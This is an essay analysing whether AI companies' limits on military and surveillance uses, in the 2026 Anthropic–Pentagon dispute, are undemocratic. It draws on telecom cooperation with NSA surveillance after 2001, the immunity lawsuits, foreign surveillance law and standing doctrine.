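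Both men can be right. If Congress never considered a use because it was impossible, the law's permission is weak evidence that Congress wanted it. The second premise therefore fails for AI analysis of purchased records, but that does not mean Anthropic should decide for Congress. Pirate Wires quotes Amodei telling CBS that AI companies were, for now, "the ones who see this technology on the front line". That is a good reason to trust a developer's account of how often its model fails. But engineers have no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should give up for security, so it is a poor reason to let a developer decide that.

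The argument also needs some limit, since anyone who dislikes a law can call it out of date. It is more convincing if the person making it can name a fact that legislators relied on and that has since changed. For purchased data, that fact is the cost of analysis. There is no obvious equivalent for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rewrote its policy in 2023 specifically to address them, and Amodei's objection, that the technology isn't ready, doesn't depend on the law being out of date.

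Congress could also end the argument by debating the use of AI to profile Americans from purchased records and voting to allow it. Anthropic could then no longer say that nobody had decided the question, and would have to defend its refusal as a choice about its own conduct.

### May a seller decline?

Wiblin thinks that defence is sufficient. He argues that democracy requires elected leaders to make decisions about national security, but does not require private people to supply whatever those leaders want on the government's terms. He accuses Luckey of confusing the two claims. On this view, the third premise fails because a law that permits an agency to do something does not oblige anyone to help.

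A company's refusal to sell leaves the law unchanged but can still affect what the government manages to do. Many American states authorise lethal injection by statute, which is an explicit form of democratic approval. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer barred the sale of its products for executions. This did not change any state's death penalty law, and states could look for other suppliers or methods, but refusals by Pfizer and other manufacturers made executions harder to carry out.

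Luckey says he will always follow the government's decisions about who he "can and cannot sell to". American law forbids many arms sales but imposes no general duty to sell. Congress can create specific duties, as it did in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise certain defence orders. Hegseth threatened to use that law against Anthropic but chose the supply-chain designation instead. Elected officials may compel a company to supply them only if a statute like this one authorises it, and only within any limits Congress set.

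Wiblin's argument is easier to accept for an engineer who is asked to work on something she thinks is wrong than for a large company whose executives make one decision that affects an entire army. Thompson bases a separate argument on that difference in power, and he says this argument has nothing to do with belief in democracy. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if AI is that dangerous, no state will tolerate a company that controls it independently, so Anthropic must either accept a subservient position or expect the government to destroy the company.

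Wiblin replies that this may predict what governments do without justifying it. He adds that a government with this fear would worry about the whole industry, but the Pentagon singled out one company. OpenAI and xAI offered the Pentagon looser contract terms, but that would not make them less dangerous as rivals to the state. Michael was still trying to close a deal with Anthropic after the Pentagon had signed the designation, which supports Wiblin's argument.

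Luckey has a better argument about interpretation. In a post that Stratechery quotes, he asks what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive". Is an aircraft carrier defending itself if parked off the coast of a country that regards it as a threat? If a company answers such questions during an operation, it is making military decisions.

This matters more if the supplier keeps making decisions after the contract is signed. Commanders can plan around a fixed rule announced beforehand or use something else, but if they must ask the supplier's permission case by case, the supplier takes part in the operation. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let a company object to individual uses. That demand is much easier to defend than a demand that the company drop its limits altogether. The phone call for exceptions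 that Michael described would have come close to case-by-case permission, but Anthropic's existing contract gave the company no such role.

### Can the government buy elsewhere?

A refusal does less to change policy if another company will do the work. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and Elon Musk's company xAI also made a deal. Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, likewise continued after Google left it in 2018 following protests by thousands of Google employees. Luckey uses Google's departure as an example when he warns that such refusals could give Silicon Valley executives more power over foreign policy than the President. By March 2026, the US command for the Middle East was using a Maven platform from the data company Palantir, with Claude inside it, to identify targets in Iran, according to the law professor Abiri (2026)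 in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*.

The Pentagon replies that by then it depended on Claude. In February, Axios reported that the military used no other model for its most sensitive work, and quoted a defence official who said the problem was that Anthropic was "that good". *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders' alarm when they realised how indispensable the company was. Lazarus cites a Defense One report that replacing Claude could take months.

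Michael gave a more frightening account at a conference in early March. He said he had reviewed AI contracts from the Biden years and found dozens of restrictions affecting commands responsible for Iran, China and South America. According to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* (2026), he said the model could theoretically "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the terms. He did not name the supplier. If he meant Anthropic, his account fits the company's older, broader terms better than the two limits that remained in 2026. Anthropic also could not have switched off the version of Claude that the Pentagon was running.

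Abiri notes that US forces kept using Claude in Iran after Trump's ban because it was too deeply integrated to remove. This shows that the military did depend on Claude, but also that the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms without immediately losing the model. The realistic danger was that the military would eventually need a newer version or a new contract and have no good alternative.

That danger shrank once several companies had agreements for classified work, but it could return if the few companies able to build the best models all adopted the same ban. Their boards would then be setting something close to a national rule without a vote in Congress. OpenAI's announced "red lines" already resembled Anthropic's, although its published clauses mostly deferred to the law.

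Some people want the government to avoid the problem by owning its models. An opinion article on Fox News argues that the state should own its core military algorithms, as it directed earlier strategic projects. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, suggests open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A government that holds the weights can keep running the model even if the developer changes its policy. Grogan is too optimistic that open models have caught up. The best closed ones still lead, so the Pentagon would probably give up some quality. But the option matters for the objection because the government's dependence on one supplier results partly from how it chooses to buy.

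### What if every supplier had a veto?

A refusal is easy to support when one dislikes the government and likes the company. An article on Lawfare calls siding with Anthropic against the Trump administration "the easy case" and contrasts it with a hypothetical in which xAI refuses to support a more normal President in 2029. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel similarly imagines Musk selling the military access to Starlink, his satellite network, while reserving the right to cut it off during a war that he considered unjust or that Congress had not authorised. Patel thinks the wording sounds reasonable, but that a military could not rely on such a supplier.

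The problem grows with the number of suppliers. A military AI system might need chips from one company, cloud computing from another and a model from a third. If each attached its own moral conditions, a lawful operation could need approval from several boards, any of which could stop it. A single refusal would not amount to corporate rule, but several together could prevent an elected government from carrying out policies that Congress had approved.

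This is the best reason for a government to insist on "all lawful uses", even when it has no plans for the particular use that a company forbids. But the concern is reliability, which a government can often get in other ways. It can require long notice before a supplier withdraws, keep a second supplier ready, or insist that all limits be fixed before engineers build anything around the model. A draft rule for civilian agencies already calls for an "irrevocable" licence for any lawful purpose, as Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) report in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*. An irrevocable licence would deal with sudden withdrawal even if it didn't cover every lawful use.

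Wiblin, Patel and Thompson disagree about democracy, but all three accept that the government may stop using a supplier. Wiblin grants that the practical worry could justify ending the contract and finding a simpler supplier. Patel says that as Secretary he would probably have refused to use Anthropic's models too. Thompson says one could argue that the standoff was ending as it should, with the Pentagon replacing Claude.

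### Scholars who trust neither side

Several writers think neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon should write these rules. Abiri credits Anthropic for resisting, but says the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He wants the rules to come from legislatures, treaties and the public.

Abiri also thinks that careful procedures cannot solve the problem. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), he discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta's power to make them. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could publish exact definitions and an appeals process for its limits and still have no public mandate.

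The comparison is imperfect, though, because ordinary users have little say in a platform's rules and often have no alternative. The Pentagon negotiates its contracts, can hire a competitor, and belongs to a government that can change the law. A private rule that the state agrees to needs less public authority than one that governs millions of people who never negotiated it.

Abiri's evidence that the public would write different rules is also indirect. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked a representative sample of about a thousand Americans to propose principles for an AI model. Their principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. The experiment covered a chatbot's general behaviour, so it is weak evidence of what the same people would decide about weapons or surveillance. The YouGov poll suggests that many of them might side with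 the company on military restrictions.

In *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, University of Texas communication scholar Strover (2026) sees "no real hero" in the dispute. She points out that Claude was already part of products from Palantir, which is deeply invested in surveillance, and that American communications companies have long fought the government over the terms on which they do business. She would rather build democratic institutions that can govern AI than trust either a state or a company.

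Allison-Hope and Levine, two human-rights consultants, want companies to follow international human rights law, because national laws can fall short of human rights standards and governments can show that they don't intend to obey their own laws. They accept that "all lawful use" sounds reasonable, since governments exist to serve the public and companies answer to shareholders. But they worry that a company that sells in many countries will find it harder to refuse this demand from an autocracy once it has accepted it in the United States.

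The second premise assumes that the law reflects what voters chose. An autocrat's law does not, so the objection gives no reason to defer to it. A developer that sells worldwide therefore needs some standard besides local law. Human rights law is a better standard than a chief executive's conscience, because states wrote it together and many agreed to be bound by it. But its rules on privacy and the use of force are broad, so a company applying them to a particular contract would still be deciding for itself what they meant.

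Many critics of the Pentagon also want Congress to decide. A group of defence and AI leaders asked it to in a statement from the Foundation for American Innovation, arguing that a contract dispute is the wrong place to define the limits. Cato agrees that Congress should decide. But leaving the decision to Congress doesn't settle whether a company should, in the meantime, supply a use that Congress has not considered.

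### When is the objection strong?

The charge that refusal is undemocratic is strongest when the government cannot replace what the company supplies, Congress has expressly approved the purpose, and the company keeps the power to interfere after the sale. Suppose Congress funded an AI system for missile warning, only one developer could provide it, and the developer reserved the right to approve each use. If its executives refused during an attack, they would be overriding a democratic decision, and the freedom to choose their customers would be a weak justification.

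Anthropic's limits were far from that. Some uses covered by its surveillance limit had more support from Congress than others. Refusing to search messages collected under Section 702 for Americans' communications would have opposed a practice that Congress had debated and kept. Congress had made no such decision about profiling people from purchased records, so the objection is weak against refusing that use, which was Amodei's main example.

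The Pentagon had more support for opposing the weapons limit than for opposing the limit on AI profiling, because it could cite a published policy that Congress had tolerated. But no statute approved fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon said its AI did not select or strike targets on its own. The limit would be harder to defend if Congress authorised such a weapon and the Pentagon could find no other suitable model.

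In early 2026 the Pentagon's best argument was its dependence on Claude. That dependence was a good reason to find other suppliers quickly and to refuse any contract that would let a company interrupt an operation. It was much less of a reason to punish Anthropic for declining new terms, especially after Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch providers. Anthropic called the designation a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government. Whatever the courts decide, the designation went further than the democratic objection can justify, because buying from another supplier is enough to restore the government's choice.

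## Are limits that repeat the law free of the democratic objection?

A limit that repeats the law leaves the government every option it had before, because the Constitution or Congress has already ruled out the forbidden uses. A company that refuses to help with those uses therefore doesn't change any decision that voters' representatives made. Michael complained about terms that went beyond the law, which suggests that he would not have objected to terms that stayed within it.

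Nobody has a duty to help with an illegal act either, and some companies have a legal duty not to. Under US statutes, a phone company can be liable if it gives the government its customers' messages or call records without proper legal authority, so a phone company that refuses an unlawful request is doing what Congress required. AI developers have fewer duties of this kind, because those statutes mostly concern a provider's own customers, and agencies usually want a model to analyse data they already hold. But a developer that declines to help an agency break the law still takes no decision away from voters.

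### Who applies the rule?

Repeating the law answers only half of the democratic objection. Suppose a car manufacturer installs software that stops its cars from exceeding the speed limit. Drivers can't accuse the manufacturer of inventing the limit, but they may still object to a car company policing them. The software will also hold back an ambulance that may lawfully speed on an emergency call, unless somebody has exempted it.

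A limit that repeats the law avoids the content objection, which is that a company forbids something the law allows. It still faces the enforcer objection, which is that a company decides whether its customer has broken a rule and then acts on that decision. Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations was partly an enforcer objection. A commander would dislike such a veto even if the company promised to use it only against illegal operations.

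To enforce a limit that repeats the law, a company first has to interpret the law. That is easy if an agency wants to intercept every domestic phone call, but much harder if a contract bars "unlawful" searches for information about Americans in messages collected under Section 702, since courts have not settled whether those searches need a warrant. A company that blocks them has in effect decided that they need one. If it leaves the interpretation to the government, the limit may restrict very little. EFF argues that the government has mostly read "applicable law" loosely enough to permit mass surveillance.

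A company may also block something before any court could consider it. In an emergency, FISA lets the Attorney General authorise a wiretap at once and apply for a court order within seven days. A filter that required the order first would stop a wiretap that Congress allows. Police usually need approval before a search too, but they get it from a judge, who, unlike a filter, can listen to their reasons.

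Company lawyers also have reason to be cautious. A company that helps with illegal surveillance may face lawsuits from millions of people, while one that refuses to help with lawful surveillance usually loses a contract at most. A sensible lawyer will therefore advise refusing some requests that are probably lawful. In practice, the limit then goes beyond the law, and the content objection applies again to those requests.

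A company could also enforce its limits selectively, overlooking violations under a President it likes and objecting to the same conduct under the next one. Prosecutors also choose their cases, but voters can remove the officials who supervise them. Anthropic had little opportunity to do this at the Pentagon because it couldn't see how the Department used Claude. A developer that monitors a customer directly, as OpenAI says it can, has more opportunity.

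Nobody can obey the law without interpreting it, so the enforcer objection can't mean that a company should never judge what is legal. Soldiers also have to judge whether their orders are legal. Military law requires them to refuse a plainly illegal order, but they disobey a doubtful one at their own risk. A developer could use a similar threshold and refuse only what is clearly unlawful. It would then make few decisions that a court might reverse, but it would go along with doubtful programmes that the government's lawyers had approved in secret. American phone companies had to decide whether to go along with such a programme in 2001.

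### How the phone companies responded after 2001

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to collect several kinds of communications data without court orders, including the contents of some international calls and emails and bulk records of who had called whom. The agency needed help from the companies that ran the networks. A 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general describes how the agency got that help, referring to each company only by a letter.

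Before Bush signed the authorisation, companies A and B had asked the agency how they could help. Company B had noticed odd patterns in domestic calls around the time of the attacks and offered its records, but the agency had no authority to accept them and suggested that the company contact the FBI. After 4 October, agency staff approached companies A, B and C and told them that participation was voluntary. All three agreed to take part. Companies A and B eventually sent hourly or daily files of their long-distance and international call records.

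In return, the companies received letters from the agency, which sent 147 written requests for assistance between October 2001 and December 2006. In the first ones, the agency assured the companies that the President had authorised the programme with the Attorney General's legal agreement.

Other companies were more hesitant. In early 2002 the agency asked company E for call records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The company's chief executive agreed, but its general counsel eventually decided against it. Company F's chief executive also agreed, but the company stayed out because it feared lawsuits. Company G wanted advice from an outside lawyer. The agency decided that the risk of telling one more person outweighed the value of the company's help, and dropped the request. Company C was already taking part when its lawyers asked for a written opinion from the Attorney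 General and a direct order to comply. It received both in August 2003.

The public learned of one refusal in May 2006, when USA Today reported that the agency had been collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans and that the phone company Qwest had declined to take part. In a statement carried by The Washington Times (2006), the lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, said that the government had asked for the records of Qwest's 15 million customers in the autumn of 2001 without a warrant or approval from the surveillance court. Nacchio concluded that handing them over would violate the privacy rules in the Telecommunications Act. In the same statement, quoted by CBS News, the lawyer said that officials had shown a "disinclination" to use any legal process.

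USA Today's sources added that Qwest's lawyers had asked the agency to go to the surveillance court. As The Salt Lake Tribune relayed it, the agency refused because the court "might not agree with them". If that is accurate, officials doubted that a judge would approve the request. But the account comes from anonymous sources and can't be confirmed from the inspector general's draft, which names no companies.

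Nacchio's own story also changed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged* reported that, in court papers made public in 2007, he dated the agency's proposal to a meeting on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the attacks. He may have been describing a separate request. In ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*, he alleges that the NSA and other agencies withheld contracts from Qwest after it refused. He had an obvious motive to say this, because he was fighting a conviction for insider trading and part of his defence was that he had expected secret government contracts. Nobody has proved the retaliation, but there is better evidence that the government asked Qwest for records and that Qwest refused.

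It is less clear which companies cooperated. USA Today had named AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth, but seven weeks later it conceded it could not establish that Verizon or BellSouth had contracted with the agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newspaper Modifies NSA Report* (2006). According to an ACLU press release, *Lawmakers Confirm NSA Spying Program* (2006), five members of Congress told USA Today that AT&T had taken part and BellSouth had not. Three members said that Verizon had not, but that its subsidiary MCI had.

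### The lawsuits and the immunity

In the best-known customer lawsuit, *Hepting v. AT&T Corporation*, the plaintiffs accused AT&T of giving the NSA access to the communications of millions of Americans. They supported the claim with documents from Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, about equipment at a company building in San Francisco. AT&T and the government both asked the court to dismiss the case, but in 2006 a federal judge in San Francisco refused.

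At the hearing, the judge asked AT&T's lawyer whether the company could have refused the government access to its facilities. The lawyer said it could, and that it certainly would if it believed anything illegal was happening. AT&T thus accepted that it had to judge whether the government's requests were legal, but argued that it shouldn't be liable for judging wrongly.

Congress had already made that judgment easier. By statute, customers can't sue a phone company under the surveillance statutes if the Attorney General, or another authorised official, has certified in writing that no warrant is required and that the request meets all statutory requirements. AT&T wanted broader immunity, covering any request that officials had assured it was lawful. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that this would make the certification procedure pointless. He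 also thought that no "reasonable entity" could have believed it was legal to sweep up the domestic communications of nearly all AT&T's customers. But he was assuming at that stage that the customers' allegations were true, and no court ever tested them at trial.

In 2008 Congress gave the companies most of what AT&T had wanted. It required courts to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified that one of five conditions applied. One condition covered a company that had helped with a counterterrorism programme the President authorised between September 2001 and January 2007, if the company had received a written request saying that officials had found the programme lawful. Another covered a company that had given no help. The certification could be secret, so the public might not learn which condition applied.

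A federal appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011 in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*, ending 33 lawsuits. It quoted a Senate committee's warning that if the suits continued, companies "might be unwilling to cooperate with lawful Government requests in the future". The court stressed that people could still sue the government. One such suit, described in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, was dismissed in 2010 and revived in 2011, but eventually ended without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

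### Did private enforcement protect anyone?

The government's assurances were at least partly wrong. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that one of the programme's four kinds of collection, bulk records of internet traffic, violated FISA and the federal wiretap statute. Companies had been helping with it for more than two years, relying on letters in which the government told them the programme was lawful. When the Attorney General's approval stopped, the government wrote in its next letters that the President's counsel had approved the programme instead. An attentive company lawyer might have noticed the change, but couldn't have known the reason for it.

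This counts against trusting whatever a government's lawyers say, but it doesn't follow that a company should settle the law itself. According to Nacchio's lawyer, Qwest objected because the government had no warrant or court approval, so a valid order would have removed that objection. Insisting on legal process best withstands the enforcer objection, because the company only checks whether a judge has approved the request and leaves the harder legal judgment to the judge.

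After newspapers exposed the wiretapping in December 2005, another provider told the NSA that it was worried about handing over call records without a court order. The agency's general counsel later told the inspector general that this was why the government took the call records programme, which had rested on the President's word, to the surveillance court. The court issued its first order in May 2006, bringing the programme under judges' supervision.

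Customers gained less than the company did. The order gave the agency essentially the same power to collect call records in bulk, but now the company was legally compelled to hand them over. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the statute behind the order had never authorised bulk collection. The company therefore had a court order to rely on for nine years while the agency collected its customers' records under an invalid reading of the law.

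Private enforcement was also uneven. If one company refused, its customers kept their privacy, while neighbours whose company complied did not, although they had the same legal rights. Much of the companies' reluctance came from fear of lawsuits, which became a weaker reason to refuse doubtful requests once Congress had protected companies that relied on written assurances.

In the 2008 law, Congress excused companies that had trusted the government, but it did not require companies to trust the government or punish any that had refused. A supporter of the Pentagon who cited the law as a democratic decision that companies shouldn't have to second-guess the government would be reading too much into it. The law is better evidence that private enforcement is fragile, because a legislature that finds such enforcement inconvenient can remove most of a company's motive for it without changing anyone's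 rights.

### Repeating the law repeats its gaps

Civil-liberties groups make nearly the opposite criticism, that repeating the law protects people too little. In its account of the Anthropic lawsuit, EFF (2026) gives the example of an agency using AI to infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque. The model would combine the person's visits to the mosque's website, the accounts they follow and their location during prayers. No clear rule forbids the inference, so a limit that only repeats the law would allow much of this.

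EFF says that nobody, including the technology companies, wants people's privacy to depend on those companies, but it still thinks they should be free to set their own limits while Congress does nothing. That position is consistent, but it gives up the main advantage of repeating the law, because the further a developer's limit goes to protect people whom the law leaves exposed, the more open it is to the content objection.

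How much of the law the limit repeats also matters a great deal. Because of *Smith v. Maryland*, a phone company whose only rule was to respect the Constitution might have handed over its call records in 2001. Qwest refused, citing a statute. A developer that says it follows "the Constitution" may be promising much less than one that says it follows "the law", at least for information that people have shared with a company.

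### What about foreigners?

Foreigners abroad are the largest group that US law leaves out. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, points out that the Fourth Amendment does not restrict American surveillance of them, and that Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 permit it. If a developer's limits only repeat those rules, they give a Dutch or Kenyan citizen almost no protection.

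Limits that go beyond the law can have the same fault. Anthropic's surveillance limit went beyond US law but still protected only people in the United States. Foreigners do have some legal protection. President Biden's 2022 executive order requires American signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, including when its targets are foreign. Irion notes that the order still stands but doubts how much it protects anyone under the current administration. A President could also revoke it without asking Congress.

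The democratic argument for deferring to the law is weaker when the government spies on foreigners. An American voter can at least try to replace the legislators who allowed an agency to buy her location records, but a Kenyan journalist has no say in the American law that exposes her messages. Still, voters expect their government to spy on hostile states, and a company that refused to support any foreign surveillance would be refusing to help with one of an intelligence agency's main jobs.

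A constitution can protect foreigners abroad without ending foreign intelligence, as Germany's does. In May 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a case brought mainly by journalists working outside Germany, who challenged the law governing the country's foreign intelligence service. The government argued that the constitution's protection of private communications did not cover foreigners abroad. The court disagreed, holding that German authorities must respect these rights wherever they act.

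The court allowed bulk interception but required parliament to limit how much data the service collects and for what purposes, protect journalists' and lawyers' confidential contacts, and create independent oversight with court-like powers. It left the old law in force until the end of 2021 to give parliament time to replace it.

So two agencies could accept the same ban on "unconstitutional surveillance" but be bound by different rules. If the German service intercepted a Kenyan journalist's emails in bulk without these safeguards, it would violate the German constitution, but the NSA could probably do the same without violating the American one. The ruling doesn't protect Germans from the NSA either, because the German constitution binds only German authorities.

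### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

Microsoft faced this problem in 2025. In August, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He said a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

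Smith's stated reason was Microsoft's rule against providing technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, which he said the company applied in every country. He did not claim that Israel had broken Israeli law. The rule goes beyond the law for any customer whose own law allows such surveillance. The content objection therefore applies, but it is weak here because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank do not vote in Israeli elections and had no say in the law that governed their calls.

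The case also shows how hard it is to enforce such a rule. In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had announced that it had found no evidence of the Israeli military breaking its terms. Journalists then found evidence the company had missed. Microsoft said that during the second review it relied on its own business records and did not read the customer's data. This protects customers but makes it hard for a company to discover violations. Microsoft could withdraw its help but could not end the surveillance, and by September the unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere.

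### Which country's law should a developer repeat?

A developer that sells to many governments has at least four possible standards:

| Law that the limit repeats | Consequence | Who has reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer's own law | The rules change from one government to the next | People whom that government's law doesn't protect |
| The developer's home law | Foreign agencies lose powers their own legislatures gave them | Other democracies |
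| The strictest law among its customers | One country's court in effect sets the rules for every agency | All the other customers |
| International human rights law | The developer must apply broad principles to particular uses | Governments that interpret the principles differently |

Applying American law in every country could be undemocratic. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. A year later the British Parliament passed a law that lets intelligence agencies obtain phone records in bulk, with a warrant that a minister issues and a judicial commissioner approves. If an American developer barred British agencies from using its model on those records because US law forbids collecting them in bulk, it would override an express decision by an elected legislature, and the content objection is strongest in such a case.

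Repeating each customer's own law avoids this problem among democracies. It does not solve the problem of autocracies, which led Allison-Hope and Levine to prefer human rights law. They cite the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which tell companies facing conflicting requirements to "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights". Companies should also investigate beforehand whether their products are likely to harm people's rights.

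Local law and the Principles conflict less than that wording suggests. A developer is usually free to decline lawful work, so they conflict only if the state orders it to help. The Principles aren't binding, though, and human rights law is less strict about surveillance than many activists would like. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found faults in Britain's earlier system of bulk interception but accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk with adequate safeguards. A developer that bans all mass surveillance therefore goes beyond human rights law too.

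The most defensible arrangement is probably for the developer to repeat each customer's own law and add a short list of uses it refuses everywhere, such as tracking people because of their religion or political opinions. Human rights law gives good reasons to refuse both kinds of tracking, and governments could read the list before they buy. Some refusals would still go beyond local law, and the developer should say so openly. The content objection to these refusals is weakest where the people under surveillance have no vote.

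## Who decides when the law is unclear?

When a developer's usage limits only repeat the law that binds its government customer, whether they allow a legally unsettled use, such as an agency's purchase of phone-location records, depends on whose interpretation of the law counts. Several bodies in the United States can interpret or change the law, and their powers differ widely.

| Decider | What it can do | Main limit |
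|---|---|---|
| Agency lawyers | Approve or stop their own agency's plans | They advise the officials who want to go ahead |
| Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | Give legal opinions that the executive branch treats as binding | It can keep its opinions secret, and courts need not follow them |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Approve or refuse surveillance that FISA covers | It usually hears only the government, and it has no authority over purchased data or weapons |
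| Ordinary federal courts | Interpret statutes and the Constitution, and order officials to stop | Someone whom the practice has harmed must sue |
| Congress | Rewrite the statute | It often fails to agree, and it cannot permit what the Constitution forbids |
| The company | Refuse, withdraw its product or sue over its contract | Its view of the law binds nobody else |

Agency lawyers usually decide first, and often nobody outside the government reviews their decision. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' location data without a warrant. When Senator Ron Wyden objected in 2021, the Pentagon replied that the agency's lawyers had approved the practice.

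The Office of Legal Counsel advises the President and settles legal disagreements between agencies. Officials who rely on its opinions have little reason to fear prosecution. Laperruque describes memos from 2001 in which the office claimed that the government could legally conduct dragnet surveillance and torture. Until the office revoked them as unsound, the memos were in effect the law for everyone in the executive branch. In 2004 many Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the surveillance programme, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. This internal check had some effect, but it depended on who held a few senior jobs, and the public didn't know about it at the time.

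The problem also affects the use of force. Laperruque warns against making the executive the only judge of the law, citing American attacks on boats in the Caribbean that continued despite extensive analysis finding them unlawful. No court reviews the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons directive before the military fields a weapon, so the Pentagon's own lawyers and officials decide what "appropriate" human judgment means.

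A company may not know enough about how the government uses its tools to judge whether that use is lawful. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

### Why ordinary courts often never rule

Federal courts decide only real disputes. A person who sues must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. This requirement, called standing, is hard to meet if the government keeps its surveillance secret.

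The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged Section 702 on the day it became law. They regularly spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to watch, and they took expensive precautions to keep those conversations private. An appeals court let them sue because it thought the government was reasonably likely to intercept their messages. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

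Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that the challengers would suffer harm only if the government targeted their foreign contacts, chose Section 702 over its other powers, got the surveillance court's approval, succeeded in intercepting the contacts' communications, and picked up the challengers' own messages in the process. He considered each of these five steps speculative. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer thought the harm was as likely as most future events that people predict by common sense. The two views are easier to reconcile if we suppose that each step is 90 per cent likely and independent of the others. The chance of all five would then be about 59 per cent, which is likely but far from certain.

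The challengers' precautions did not give them standing either, because the Court would not let people create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that might never happen. The challengers warned that nobody would then be able to test the law. Alito replied that this was no reason to find standing, and that others could still raise the issue. He said that the surveillance court would review the government's procedures, prosecutors would have to tell defendants if they used evidence from the surveillance, and a company could challenge an order to assist.

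Defendants could not use this route at the time because prosecutors were not notifying them, although the government had assured the Court that it did. Prosecutors began giving notice only later in 2013. Companies could use the route open to them, and Yahoo already had.

Even someone with standing can lose a case because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians who died in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Court accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described mistakes in maintaining and flying the aircraft but gave no details of the secret equipment on board.

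The privilege can end a whole lawsuit. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Virginia thought the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had enough evidence of standing to continue its challenge to the NSA's interception of internet traffic. The court dismissed the case anyway, because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

Courts are even more reluctant to rule on military decisions. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric in Yemen, sued to stop the government from killing his son. A judge in Washington ruled that the father lacked standing and that the decision belonged to the elected branches. The government killed Anwar al-Awlaki in a drone strike the following year.

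According to Astral Codex Ten, presidents have long claimed an inherent constitutional power to order foreign-intelligence surveillance. Because courts have declined to hear the cases that would test this claim, it has become the executive's standard argument that such surveillance is lawful. The courts have not endorsed the argument, but an agency with a contract for "all lawful uses" can rely on it until they rule.

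### Bulk phone records, 2001–2015

The NSA's collection of Americans' phone records is one of the few secret programmes that every decision-maker in the table eventually had to consider. It began in October 2001 on the President's authority alone, with the support of the Office of Legal Counsel. In 2006 the government took the programme to the surveillance court, relying on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act.

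Section 215 let the government ask the surveillance court to order a company to produce "any tangible things" relevant to an authorised investigation, such as one into terrorism. The statute seems to describe requests for particular records. But the government argued that the records of nearly all calls were relevant, because analysts needed the whole set to find the contacts of terrorists they had not yet identified. A surveillance-court judge accepted this argument in May 2006. The court renewed its order about every ninety days, according to the oversight board's summary reprinted in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014).

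The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Midpage's case summary *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015) explains that an analyst started with one suspicious phone number, called a seed, and traced its contacts outward in "hops". Until 2014 the NSA could go three hops from the seed. If every phone had 75 contacts with no overlap, the second hop would reach 5,625 phones and the third more than 420,000.

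The surveillance court did supervise the programme. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton learned that the NSA had been automatically checking new records against a list of about 17,800 phone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the required standard of suspicion. For six months he made the agency get the court's approval for each number it used to search the records, except in emergencies. But he learned of the violation only because the government reported it. He was also enforcing the court's conditions on the programme, not reconsidering whether Section 215 allowed it. No surveillance-court judge wrote a full explanation of why the statute permitted bulk collection until August 2013, after the programme had become public. The court released that explanation the following month.

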